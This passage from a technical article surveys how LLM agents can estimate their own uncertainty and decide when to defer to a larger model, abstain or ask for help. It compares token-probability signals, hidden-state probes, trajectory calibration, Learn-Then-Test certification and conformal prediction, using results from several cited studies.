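Ye and colleagues dealt with this by parsing each call into its function and arguments, so that argument order no longer mattered. A model trained to judge whether two sentences imply each other, the usual tool for grouping prose, did worse than exact text matching. Parsing doesn't settle every case, however. Lin and colleagues point out that two different SQL queries may return the same records, and that two identical calls may have different results if the database has changed between them. Calls that look almost the same can also have different effects. For example, refund(order=1) and refund(order=2) differ by one character but refund different orders. Whether two actions are equivalent depends on their effects, so a designer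 has to define equivalence for each tool.

Sampling needs only the model's text output, but it is expensive. *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) gives five to ten as the usual number of samples. At the earlier prices of 1 cent for a small-model call and 10 cents for a large-model call, ten samples cost as much as the large-model call they might save. Sampling a single proposed action several times is harmless because the agent doesn't execute the alternatives, but repeating a whole run could send the same email ten times.

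Ye and colleagues compared these signals on eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters, using 1,000 requests that required the model to choose functions and fill in their arguments.

| Signal | AUROC | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | 0.76 | none |
| Least likely token | 0.72 | none |
| Average log-probability | 0.71 | none |
| Semantic entropy, comparing text | 0.72 | 10 |
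| Semantic entropy, comparing parsed calls | 0.74 | 10 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 1 |
| Number of tokens alone | 0.61 | none |

The summed log-probability did best and took the least compute. Sampling ten attempts added little because the model is nearly certain of most tokens, so the attempts were often the same call with different punctuation. Taking more samples or adding randomness made semantic entropy as good as the summed log-probability on requests that the tools could serve, but not on those they couldn't. On the hardest set of requests, abstaining on the 30% with the lowest summed log-probability over meaningful tokens raised accuracy from 79% to 86%.

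### Reading internal states

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the proposed action is right. It requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled calls for training, but takes almost no compute to run. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) found probes effective on 18 models. The probes detected arguments of the right type with the wrong value, such as a valid order number belonging to another order, which ordinary error logs could miss. They also detected kinds of error absent from their training data.

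Probes are particularly useful when a model is confident in a tool that doesn't fit the request. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that has to find the area of a triangle but has only a body-mass-index calculator. It calls the calculator and enters the triangle's height as a person's height, and its uncertainty is too low to trigger a threshold. The paper compares how many such calls each signal could stop if allowed to block 5% of the necessary ones. A trained probe stopped 56%, P(True) 37%, mean token entropy 35% and the summed log-probability 21%.

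That last result conflicts with the table above, and the kinds of errors each study counted explain only part of the difference. Ye and colleagues mostly counted wrong functions and arguments, which tend to produce unlikely tokens. But when they added requests that no tool could handle, the summed log-probability still had the best AUROC, at 0.78. The two studies also used different models, and AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a 5% limit tests only the strictest ones. Malagnino and colleagues also included any reasoning the model produced when they measured entropy, which gave that measure more text. An operator can't assume that the best signal in one study will be the best for another agent.

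T-Lens stopped 52% of the unsuitable calls without any labelled examples of them. It contrasts words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable" with their opposites to find the corresponding direction in the hidden state. It then measures how far a proposed call lies along that direction and adds the mean entropy. On two other sets of requests, T-Lens stopped 55% and 17%, while entropy alone stopped 15% and 7%. P(True) stopped 35% on the second set, which involved choosing one plugin among many. It may suit that task better because it asks directly about the chosen plugin.

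### Whether models act on their confidence

An operator could skip these calculations and tell the model to abstain when it is unsure, but this works only if the model's confidence influences what it does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested for this influence in four phases, using factual questions with four possible answers.

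In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 1,000 questions without being able to abstain, and got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each chosen answer, corrected for overconfidence using separate questions. In the second phase, they offered abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the others right. Its confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would abstain, with an effect about ten times that of the question's difficulty or topic. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%.

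To test whether confidence causes abstention or only correlates with it, the researchers changed the model's confidence directly in the third phase. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose hidden states they could edit. They took 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence, and subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. Because all the answers were correct, the difference reflected confidence and not correctness. On 500 new questions, adding this difference to the hidden state made the model more confident, and subtracting it made the model less confident. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0% at the highest.

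The researchers estimate that 67.1% of this effect came from a shift of confidence between the answers and the option to abstain, and 26.2% from a change in how the model converted confidence into a decision. The first figure is hard to interpret because their measure of the shift includes the probability of choosing to abstain, which is nearly the decision itself. The intervention still shows that something in the hidden state, closely related to confidence, controls abstention.

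In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds produced more abstentions, but GPT-4o didn't apply them literally. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma, and the researchers had to test 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well.

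The models' stated confidence also predicted abstention, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at identifying right answers. A model can therefore abstain based on a signal that is less accurate than one the operator could compute. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a similar design and found that abstention can be only loosely related to correctness. GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the questions it had got wrong, but also on 65% of those it had got right. For the newer Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 17% and 14%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often state useful confidence but still answer when a heavy penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining the better choice.

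These results are consistent with each other if confidence affects whether the model abstains, but the model sets its own threshold, which the prompt controls poorly. The results come from exam-style questions, and an agent that reasons before each tool call may behave differently. An operator who has decided how bad errors and abstentions are is still better off computing a confidence score and applying the threshold in code.

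### From one step to the whole run

If an agent is right 97% of the time at each of 20 steps, and the steps fail independently, the chance that every step is right is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. If they don't, the product can be too low or too high even when the confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated, as in Lin and colleagues' coin example. For any two steps with success probabilities a and b, the chance that both succeed is

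ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)) √(b(1 − b)),

where ρ is the correlation between their successes. For the coin, a and b are 0.5, so this gives 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which is 50% when ρ is 1 and 0% when ρ is −1.

The correct factors are conditional survival probabilities. Each is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. Their product is exactly the probability that every step succeeds. In the coin example, the first factor is 0.5 in both versions. The second is 1 if both steps need heads and 0 if they need opposite sides.

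The difference can be large over many steps. Suppose an agent gets the first step right 97% of the time. It gets each later step right 99% of the time if it has made no errors so far, but does much worse after an error. Its average accuracy at each step can still be 97%, but the chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.97 × 0.99¹⁹, or 80%, instead of the 54% it would be if errors were independent.

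Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with an agent based on the open model Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a step as right if it didn't take the agent further from the goal. The predicted share of runs with no wrong step in the first 20, found by multiplying the average success rates, was 49%, but the actual share was 62%. Over 50 steps, the predicted share was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

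Overconfidence at each step makes the product too high, and this can matter far more than clustering, which makes it too low. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions and multiplied together the confidence it stated in each answer. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the correlation.

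The conditional probabilities are hard to estimate while an agent is running, because it usually doesn't know whether its earlier steps were right. Mao notes that a confident wrong action can return a misleading result that makes the agent more certain at the next step. Records of past runs help less as runs get longer, because fewer of them remain free of errors. If 5% of steps fail, about 38 of 100 recorded runs reach step 20 without an error. Agents also recover from some errors, so a run can succeed despite a failed step.

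### Calibration at checkpoints

An alternative is to estimate directly the chance that the whole run will succeed, and to update the estimate after each step. Lin and colleagues propose testing such estimates with trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). Each step of each run is a checkpoint, which pairs the estimate at that step with whether the run eventually succeeded. The method sorts all the checkpoints into bins by estimate, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. In each bin, it takes the absolute difference between the average estimate and the share of checkpoints whose runs succeeded. TC-ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of checkpoints in each bin. Unlike step calibration, it requires only the final outcome of each run, not labels for individual steps.

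Pooling the checkpoints can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent always estimates a 60% chance of success. Of the 100 runs at step 1, 70 eventually succeed, as do 14 of the 40 that reach step 6. Successful runs therefore account for 84 of the 140 checkpoints, or 60%, so TC-ECE is zero. But the agent is underconfident by 10 points at step 1 and overconfident by 25 points at step 6. To reveal such errors, Lin and colleagues also report the signed gap (the average estimate minus the success rate) at each step.

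The table compares the agents' stated estimates with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. The agent could take up to six steps on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, and up to 50 in ALFWorld. The table also includes the running product of the agent's confidence in each step, and the signed gap for the stated estimates early and late in the runs.

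| Agent and task | AUROC, stated estimate | AUROC, product of step confidences | AUROC, step number | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 | −10 points | +29 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 | +30 points | +83 points |

On HotpotQA, the stated estimate's small lead over the step number could be due to chance. In ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better, because successful runs finished early and failing ones continued towards the limit. Llama tended to be more confident in runs that failed, so its estimates ranked runs worse than chance. No doubt the product did better partly because it shrinks with every step and so reflects the step number.

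A stronger model was still overconfident at every step. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the same HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 66% for the Qwen agent, but its TC-ECE was 0.25, twice the Qwen agent's. Its estimates ranked runs better than the step number did, but the step number was almost uninformative because most of Gemini's runs were short and similar in length.

Late overconfidence appeared in all four tests. It is a serious problem for an agent that might defer, because it hides failure when little time is left to act. Recalibration on pooled checkpoints doesn't solve it. For the Qwen agent on HotpotQA, adjusting the estimates to fit past outcomes lowered TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged. For Llama, the same adjustment made all the estimates nearly identical. Its TC-ECE was then close to zero, but its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level.

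Confidence in single steps didn't reliably signal errors either. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first one came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models stated an average confidence of about 85% in that action. Around 60% of these runs later recovered the lost progress, but at most one in ten completed the task, because the agents had used up too many of their 50 steps.

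### Which signal to try first

The confidence signal has to come from the small model. This is often an open model running on the operator's own machines, so the operator may have better access to it than to the large one.

When token probabilities are available, the summed log-probability of the function's name and arguments is the natural first choice. It needs no extra model calls and did best in the broadest comparison on tool calls. If the agent often uses tools that don't fit the request, P(True) is worth adding and takes only one short extra model call.

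An operator with access to hidden states can train a probe once there are enough labelled calls. The probe that stopped 56% of unsuitable calls was trained on a development set of about 1,200 requests. T-Lens is an option until enough labelled calls are available, because it needs examples only of requests that required a tool.

If the operator can see only the model's text, stated confidence is the measure that takes the least compute to try first, preferably with a prompt that asks the model to look for faults. The operator should rely on it only if it is a better predictor than the step number on their own runs. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA data, 25 labelled runs were usually enough to improve calibration, but even 200 didn't improve the ranking. If stated confidence ranks poorly, more labels won't fix that, and the operator should instead sample several proposals, at least for actions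 such as refunds that are expensive to get wrong.

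## Setting the threshold

The cost rules give a threshold directly, but only if the operator can put a value on each outcome and has a well-calibrated confidence score. Other operators can choose a threshold from recorded runs. If they know how many large-model calls their budget allows, they can pick the threshold that produces that number. If they need a minimum success rate, they can test several thresholds on runs with known outcomes. If the runs are labeled with the correct action at each step, they can use conformal prediction to list the plausible actions and have the agent ask for help when the list contains more than one.

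### Meeting a call budget

ReDAct, the system that Piatrashyn and colleagues published in April 2026, uses a call budget. At each step, the small model writes its reasoning in one call and chooses an action in another. The system computes the action's uncertainty from its token probabilities. If the uncertainty is no higher than the threshold, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, the large model reasons about the step from scratch, and the agent executes the action it chooses. The small model then resumes at the next step. ReDAct never abstains, so its coverage is always 100%.

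The researchers first tested which text gives the better signal, the action or the reasoning before it. They ran the open model Qwen3-80B alone on 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, which produced 2,411 steps. ALFWorld doesn't supply a correct action for each step, so they had GPT-5.2 label each step as right or wrong, counting sensible exploration as right and pointless repetition as wrong. It labeled 1,555 steps right and 856 wrong. The table gives the AUROC of three signals on these labels.

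| Signal | Computed on the action | Computed on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Summed log-probability | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| Perplexity | 0.684 | 0.616 |

The action gave the better signal in every row, though only slightly for the summed log-probability. That sum grows with length, so it may reflect the agent reasoning for longer when it is lost. Twelve methods that compare several sampled actions all did worse than the three low-compute signals, and the best of them had an AUROC of 0.671. GPT-5.2 was also one of the large models in the later experiments, so the labels partly measure whether the large model would disagree with a step, which is useful for deferral but not quite the same as whether the step was a mistake.

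To set the threshold, the researchers chose a budget of five large-model calls per run, or 500 calls over the 100 recorded runs. They therefore needed a threshold that about 500 of the 2,411 scores (21%) exceed. Finding it doesn't require labels, calls to the large model, or calibrated scores.

They then tested the system on 400 ALFWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps each. For comparison, they also deferred steps at random, with a probability set to match the same budget.

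| Policy | Success | Large-model calls per run | Cost of 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
| Random deferral to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | 3.7 | $14.15 |
| Deferral by perplexity | 80.8% | 3.6 | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 24.7 | $45.21 |

Deferral by perplexity scored 2.5 points higher than GPT-5.2 alone and cost 64% less. The lead could be due to chance, since the standard deviations of the two results are 1.1 and 1.9 points.

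Most of the gain came from calling the large model at all, regardless of when. Random deferral raised success by 8.7 points, which is 70% of the 12.5 points gained by deferring based on perplexity. The difference is 3.8 points, but the standard deviation of the random result alone is 2.6, so this comparison by itself doesn't establish that the perplexity signal helps. However, Piatrashyn and colleagues report that guided deferral beat random deferral for every combination of models and tasks, which makes a real effect more likely. Random escalation also accounted for more than half of STEPGATE's gain on office tasks. Random deferral probably helps this much because a failing agent often repeats itself, and a different model can break the loop at almost any step.

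Deferral by perplexity was still worth the extra money. Random deferral cost $4.93 more than the small model alone and completed about 35 more tasks, or 14 cents per additional task. Deferral by perplexity cost a further $2.10 and completed about 15 more, again at 14 cents each. It cost more than random deferral because Qwen3-80B became more uncertain as a failing run went on, so the deferred steps came late, when the context was long. The average call sent GPT-5.2 about 2,900 tokens, compared with 2,200 under random deferral.

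The savings also depend on the small model's price. Running Llama 3.3 70B alone on the same tasks cost $29.24. Deferring to GPT-5.2 based on perplexity brought the total to $30.76, only a third less than using GPT-5.2 throughout.

A budget doesn't guarantee any particular success rate. The five-call budget that matched the large model on household tasks fell short of it in MiniGrid, where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal square. In 200 MiniGrid runs, Qwen3-80B succeeded 85.5% of the time, random deferral 93%, deferral by perplexity 95% and GPT-5.2 alone 99%.

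### How deferral changes the scores

ReDAct sets its threshold using runs in which the small model acted alone. Once deferral is switched on, the large model's actions lead to different states, where the small model's scores can differ from the recorded ones. Piatrashyn and colleagues give this as the reason the system missed its target number of calls. On ALFWorld, it made 3.6 calls per run instead of five.

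The random policy, which ignored the scores and deferred each step with a fixed probability of about 21%, also fell short, at 3.7 calls. At that probability, 3.7 calls correspond to about 18 steps per run, compared with 24 in the recorded runs. So the shortfall probably comes more from shorter runs than from lower scores. With deferral, more runs succeed and so end before the 50-step limit. The test tasks may also have been somewhat easier than the recorded ones.

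This error saved money, but the opposite error is also possible. If the large model begins a plan that the small model can't follow, uncertainty could rise at later steps and the system would overspend. The researchers suggest a warm-up period with deferral switched on, during which the system adjusts the threshold until the average number of calls meets the target.

An average also doesn't limit the number of calls in any one run. When ReDAct used the summed log-probability, it again averaged 3.6 calls per run, but with a standard deviation of 5.5, so many runs must have needed few calls or none, and some far more than five. An operator who can't accept an expensive run has to cap the calls separately.

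### Certifying a success rate

An operator may care more about a minimum success rate than about the number of calls. They could try 20 thresholds on recorded runs and, among those that reach the minimum, keep the one that results in the fewest calls. But some thresholds will look better on those runs than they are. If 20 unacceptable thresholds each had an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

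Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, solve this problem by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test. For an agent, the procedure has five steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration runs.
2. For each candidate, start from the assumption that its true success rate is no higher than the required floor.
3. Run the agent with that candidate and compute a p-value. This is the probability of getting at least as many successes if the true rate were exactly at the floor.
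4. Divide the total allowed probability of error by the number of candidates, which is known as the Bonferroni correction. Certify every candidate whose p-value is no higher than the result.
5. Choose any certified candidate, such as the cheapest.

Suppose the shop wants its refund agent to complete at least 70% of runs. It has 200 calibration runs for each of 20 candidate thresholds, and it accepts a 10% chance of certifying any threshold that falls short. To be certified, a threshold must then have a p-value of at most 0.10/20 = 0.005. An agent with a true completion rate of exactly 70% would complete 140 of the 200 runs on average.

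| Successes in 200 runs | Observed rate | p-value | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75% | 0.07 | no |
| 157 | 78.5% | just under 0.005 | yes |
| 165 | 82.5% | 0.00004 | yes |

A candidate threshold needs at least 157 successes to pass, which is a success rate 8.5 percentage points above the floor. The margin shrinks with more data. With 1,000 runs per candidate, a success rate of about 74% would be enough.

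The shop could also lower the number of successes a threshold needs by testing the thresholds in a fixed order. It would start with the threshold most likely to pass, usually the one that defers most, test each at the full 10% level, and stop at the first failure. A threshold would then need only 149 successes, so one with 150 would pass if all those before it had passed. The shop has to choose the order without looking at the calibration runs. If the first threshold fails, the shop certifies nothing, even if later thresholds are good.

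The same method can limit selective risk for an agent that abstains. For each threshold, the operator counts errors only among the decisions on which the agent acts. A stricter threshold leaves fewer decisions to count, so it can be harder to certify even if its true risk is lower. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on photographs, they excluded thresholds that left fewer than 25 answered images. Learn-Then-Test also doesn't require the risk to fall steadily as the threshold rises, which matters for deferral because calling the large model more often can worsen results on cases where the large model is weaker.

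An operator can set several requirements at once by computing a p-value for each and using the largest. For a limit c on the share of steps that the agent defers, if the observed share ĉ over N runs is below c, then exp(−2N(c − ĉ)²) is a valid p-value. If the shop also wanted to defer at most 30% of steps, the observed share at a threshold would have to be below about 18.5% in its 200 runs.

### Think Short, Defer Smart

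*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) applies Learn-Then-Test to an agent with two thresholds. The agent's small model runs on a local device, where long reasoning takes a lot of compute. During the reasoning, a probe reads the model's hidden state and estimates whether the model has settled on an action. When the estimate passes the first threshold, the system stops the reasoning. It then takes the action, unless the action's perplexity is above the second threshold, in which case it defers to a large model in the cloud.

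The two thresholds affect each other, so the system has to set them together. On school mathematics problems that the small model got wrong, its perplexity fell as it went on reasoning, meaning it became more confident in a wrong answer. On average, its perplexity on these problems was above the deferral threshold when the probe would have stopped the reasoning, but below it by the end.

Farzaneh and Simeone tested each pair of thresholds against two requirements, a minimum success rate and a maximum deferral rate of 70%. A certified pair is guaranteed to meet both with at least 90% probability. The system uses the certified pair that requires the least reasoning by the small model. They evaluated the system on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a minimum success rate of 85.5%, and on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, with a minimum of 69%. The small model had 7 billion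 parameters, and the large one had 14 billion on GSM8K and 32 billion on MBPP.

| Task and policy | Success | Deferred | Small model's reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, small model alone | 85.2% | 0% | 173 |
| GSM8K, full reasoning and deferral | 86.4% | 8% | 173 |
| GSM8K, short reasoning and deferral | 89.0% | 26% | 18 |
| GSM8K, large model alone | 90.6% | 100% | none |
| MBPP, small model alone | 71.9% | 0% | 1,183 |
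| MBPP, full reasoning and deferral | 77.9% | 79% | 1,206 |
| MBPP, short reasoning and deferral | 71.4% | 35% | 422 |
| MBPP, large model alone | 81.0% | 100% | none |

On GSM8K, the combined system solved more problems than the system with full reasoning and used a tenth as much reasoning, but it called the large model three times as often. Both systems gained about 1.5 percentage points of success for every 10% of problems deferred, so full reasoning with a lower deferral threshold might have solved as many. In a separate comparison, simply stopping the reasoning after 80 tokens gave 93.3% success with 16% of problems deferred, while the probe gave 91.3% with 22% deferred but used only 17 tokens.

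The MBPP result is less impressive. The combined system solved slightly fewer problems than the small model alone, even though it sent a third of them to the large model. It saved about 760 reasoning tokens per problem, not counting the large model's reasoning. If the large model reasons for as long as the small one and compute per token is proportional to model size, calling the large model adds more than twice the compute that the shorter reasoning saves. This trade-off makes sense for a device with little power or memory, but probably not for an operator who pays for both models.

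The paper also works through a certification for one split of the MBPP data. With 45 pairs of thresholds, a p-value had to be below 0.0022 to pass. The small model alone solved 119 of 154 calibration problems and failed, with a p-value of 0.013. The combined system solved 123 and passed, with a p-value of 0.0018. The calibration problems in this split were probably easier than usual. The system averaged 71% on test problems, and a policy with that long-run success rate would solve 123 or more of 154 only about once in a hundred tries. Reliably certifying a 71% success rate against a 69% floor would take several thousand problems.

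The 70% limit on deferral was loose, since the system deferred only 26% of problems on GSM8K and 35% on MBPP. An operator who budgeted from the guarantee would have to allow for two to three times as many deferrals as actually occurred. The p-value formula above and the available calibration data would have supported limits of about 31% for GSM8K and 49% for MBPP, if the researchers had chosen them in advance.

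If no pair passes both tests, the system uses the small model with full reasoning and never defers. This default always respects the limit on calls but doesn't protect the success rate. On GSM8K, the small model alone was slightly below the success-rate floor, so the default would have failed the same requirement as the thresholds. For an agent that handles money, a better default might be to use the large model throughout or pass the work to staff. The operator should choose the default based on which limit matters more.

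Learn-Then-Test has an advantage over ReDAct's method when a run has several steps, because each calibration result comes from a complete run with deferral switched on and so includes the changes that deferral causes. On HotpotQA, where the agent could take up to seven steps, Farzaneh and Simeone met both requirements with 742 reasoning tokens per run, compared with 1,312 for full reasoning. The success floor was only 22%, because these small models do poorly on the task.

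On single-step tasks, an operator can record one answer from each model and work out the results for every threshold. On longer tasks, changing the threshold may change the states the agent reaches, so each candidate threshold needs its own runs. Testing 20 thresholds with 200 runs each takes 4,000 runs. At ReDAct's cost of about 4 cents per run, that is roughly $160, but a slower or more expensive agent could make it impractical. The operator also needs a way to judge whether each run succeeded.

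### Asking when several actions are plausible

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. If a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which bowl the person means.

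KnowNo has a language model write four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and adds a fifth option, E, for an action not on the list. The system then prompts the model to choose a letter and reads the probability it assigns to each one. Comparing letters instead of whole sentences prevents an action's length from affecting its probability.

To set the cut-off, the researchers collected 400 example situations and labelled the correct option in each. For a basic 85% guarantee, the system takes the highest cut-off that the correct option reaches in at least 341 of the 400 examples. In a new situation, every option at or above that cut-off enters the set. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its correct option is equally likely to hold any rank among the 401 correct options. It therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of reaching the cut-off.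 This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

The robot acts if the set contains exactly one option and otherwise asks a person to choose. In the refund example, suppose the cut-off is 0.25. The small model gives the two lamps probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, so both enter the set and the agent asks the customer. If it gives the kettle refund 0.97, the agent goes ahead. But the set, like a single uncertainty score, doesn't show whether to ask the customer or call the large model.

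The 85% is an average over all situations, including those in which a person helps, so it doesn't limit selective risk, the error rate among unassisted actions. In a kitchen test, the robot had a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help 67% of the time. If all the failures came from the 33% of cases in which it acted alone, the selective risk would be 39%. An operator who needs to limit selective risk should test it directly with Learn-Then-Test.

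The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the plan. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. A refund agent has the same problem when it correctly approves a refund but the payment system rejects it.

A weaker model can keep the same guarantee, but with more requests for help. When GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E whatever they contained, replaced Google's PaLM 2, correct plans stayed at 87% and requests for help rose to 86%. KnowNo is best suited to short lists of actions. Piatrashyn and colleagues point out that scoring every action can take too much computation when there are many.

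### Guarantees for a whole run

A guarantee for each step weakens over a run, as the chance of success does. If the set at each step contains the correct action 95% of the time, every set may contain it in as few as 50% of ten-step runs. This happens if no run has more than one miss. To guarantee 90% for the run without assuming anything about how misses coincide, each step would need 99%, which would make the sets larger and lead the agent to ask more questions.

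Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole runs instead. They score each run by the lowest probability the correct action received at any step. For example, if the correct actions received 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, the run's score is 0.35. They then set the cut-off so that the required share of calibration runs score at or above it. The robot applies this cut-off at each step of a new run, so it doesn't need to see the whole run in advance. If the correct action's lowest probability in the new run reaches the cut-off, its probability at every other step does too, and every set contains the correct action.

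They tested this on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to preferences it knew only in part. The target success rate was 75%, and the robot completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked for help. It asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. A simpler rule, which added options until their combined probability passed a set level, needed help at 72% of the steps to reach the same share of correct plans.

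This method's guarantee assumes that the person always gives the right answer when the agent asks for help, because the calibration runs follow the correct action at every step. If a large model answers instead and makes a mistake, the next step starts from a state that the calibration runs never included. An operator who replaces the person with a large model therefore loses the guarantee, unless they recalibrate on runs that include the model's mistakes.

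### What exchangeability requires

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have come in any order. Independent cases from the same source satisfy this assumption, but successive steps of one run generally don't, because each depends on what the agent did before. *Consilience* (2026), a system that controls communication among several models, has a guarantee for each round of discussion. However, replacing a model's action in one round changes the situations in later rounds, so exchangeability in those rounds is an additional assumption. The same problem affects a threshold for single steps in an agent that defers.

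*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated models that answered alone and then showed them other models' answers. When all the others gave the same wrong answer, the share of prediction sets containing the correct answer fell from 90% to 74%. The questions were the same, but the models' scores had changed. A small model that resumes after a deferred step also has another model's work in its context, so its scores could shift similarly if that work is wrong.

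A conformal guarantee may not hold if the system chooses when to stop based on its results, even if every step is exchangeable. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) applies conformal prediction to debates among models, and its guarantee holds for any round chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a system that checks the prediction sets as it goes and stops as soon as one option remains, because it may stop in the round where the set is wrong. An agent that keeps searching until only one action looks plausible has the same weakness.

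Operators can't detect these failures by counting escalations. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) distinguishes the share of runs in which at least one set of options omits the correct answer from the share in which the agent escalates. Operators can see only the escalation rate while the agent is running, and either rate can change without the other. When a model starts giving wrong answers with high confidence, more of its sets contain a single option, so it escalates less often as its errors increase.

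Applying Learn-Then-Test to whole runs avoids the problem of dependence between steps, but new runs still have to resemble the calibration runs. A refund agent calibrated in November may meet a different mix of requests in January, when customers return presents without a receipt. An update to either model, the prompt or a tool can also change how often a given threshold leads to success. After such a change, the operator needs to test the old threshold on new calibration runs before relying on it.

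## Checking that deferral will help

A threshold identifies the points where the small model is likely to fail, but the large model may be no more likely to succeed from there. Lin and colleagues compare an agent that opens the wrong file with one that emails the wrong person. Both runs may have the same risk of failure, but an agent can close a file and can't unsend an email. Before deferring, an operator needs to know whether calling the large model would change the outcome.

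### Intervention value

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, give this quantity a definition. At a point h in a run, each option a has a value Q_a(h), which is the expected worth of the final result minus all the costs still to come. For deferring, handing over or stopping, this is the intervention value. Its advantage is the difference from letting the small model carry on:

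τ_a(h) = Q_a(h) − Q_continue(h).

If the agent has only one possible intervention, it should intervene when the advantage over continuing is positive. If it has several, it should take the option with the highest value.

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, a success scores 1, a failure −1 and stopping 0. Handing over to the large model subtracts 0.05, and every further step subtracts 0.01. In each of two hypothetical refund runs, the small model has a 10% chance of success and would need 15 more steps. In the first run, it has misread the discount rules but hasn't issued a refund, and the large model would have an 80% chance of finishing correctly in 10 steps. In the second, failed identity checks have locked the customer's account, and the large model would have the same 10% chance over the same 15 steps.

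| Run | Continue | Hand over | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules misread, nothing issued | −0.95 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Account locked | −0.95 | −1.00 | 0 |

The agent should hand over the first run and stop the second. Both runs have a failure score of 90%, so any threshold on that score treats them the same way. If the two kinds of run are equally common, the best single response is to stop both, which averages 0. An agent that could tell them apart would average 0.225.

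Better calibration can't recover the difference. In this example, the 90% was already correct for both runs. A recalibration that keeps scores in the same order might change 90% to 70%, but it would do so for both runs. An operator who can move the threshold would therefore have the same policies to choose from as before.

A failure score is still sufficient when the large model is equally reliable on every case, as Jitkrittum and colleagues showed for confidence.

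### Trying every option from the same point

Ordinary records contain only the result of the option that the agent took. To get the results of the other options, Zhang and colleagues used a method they call prefix branching. They replayed recorded runs up to a chosen point, checked that each replay matched the original step by step, and then executed every option from there. Most of their results come from ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 20 steps. The small models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The simulator's own planner served as the large model and took over the rest of the run.

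The researchers measured regret, the difference between the result of the best option at a point and that of the option the policy chose. Success and failure are 2 apart on this scale. A policy that handed over or stopped according to a failure score had an average regret of 0.506, although the score was reasonably good, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. Even when the researchers picked the thresholds using the test results, regret fell only to 0.275.

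In the most informative experiment, the researchers changed the label in a predictor's training data and kept the features, the type of predictor and the method of setting thresholds the same. The exception is the last row below, where the policy compared two predictions. The predictor read 26 features of the run so far, such as the step number, the kind of action proposed and the model's stated confidence. The researchers repeated the test on a second set of points spread evenly over each run.

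| What the predictor learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, evenly spread points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the small model would fail | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Value of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the handover would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Advantage of handing over | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Value of handing over | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Values of continuing and of handing over | 0.069 | 0.095 |

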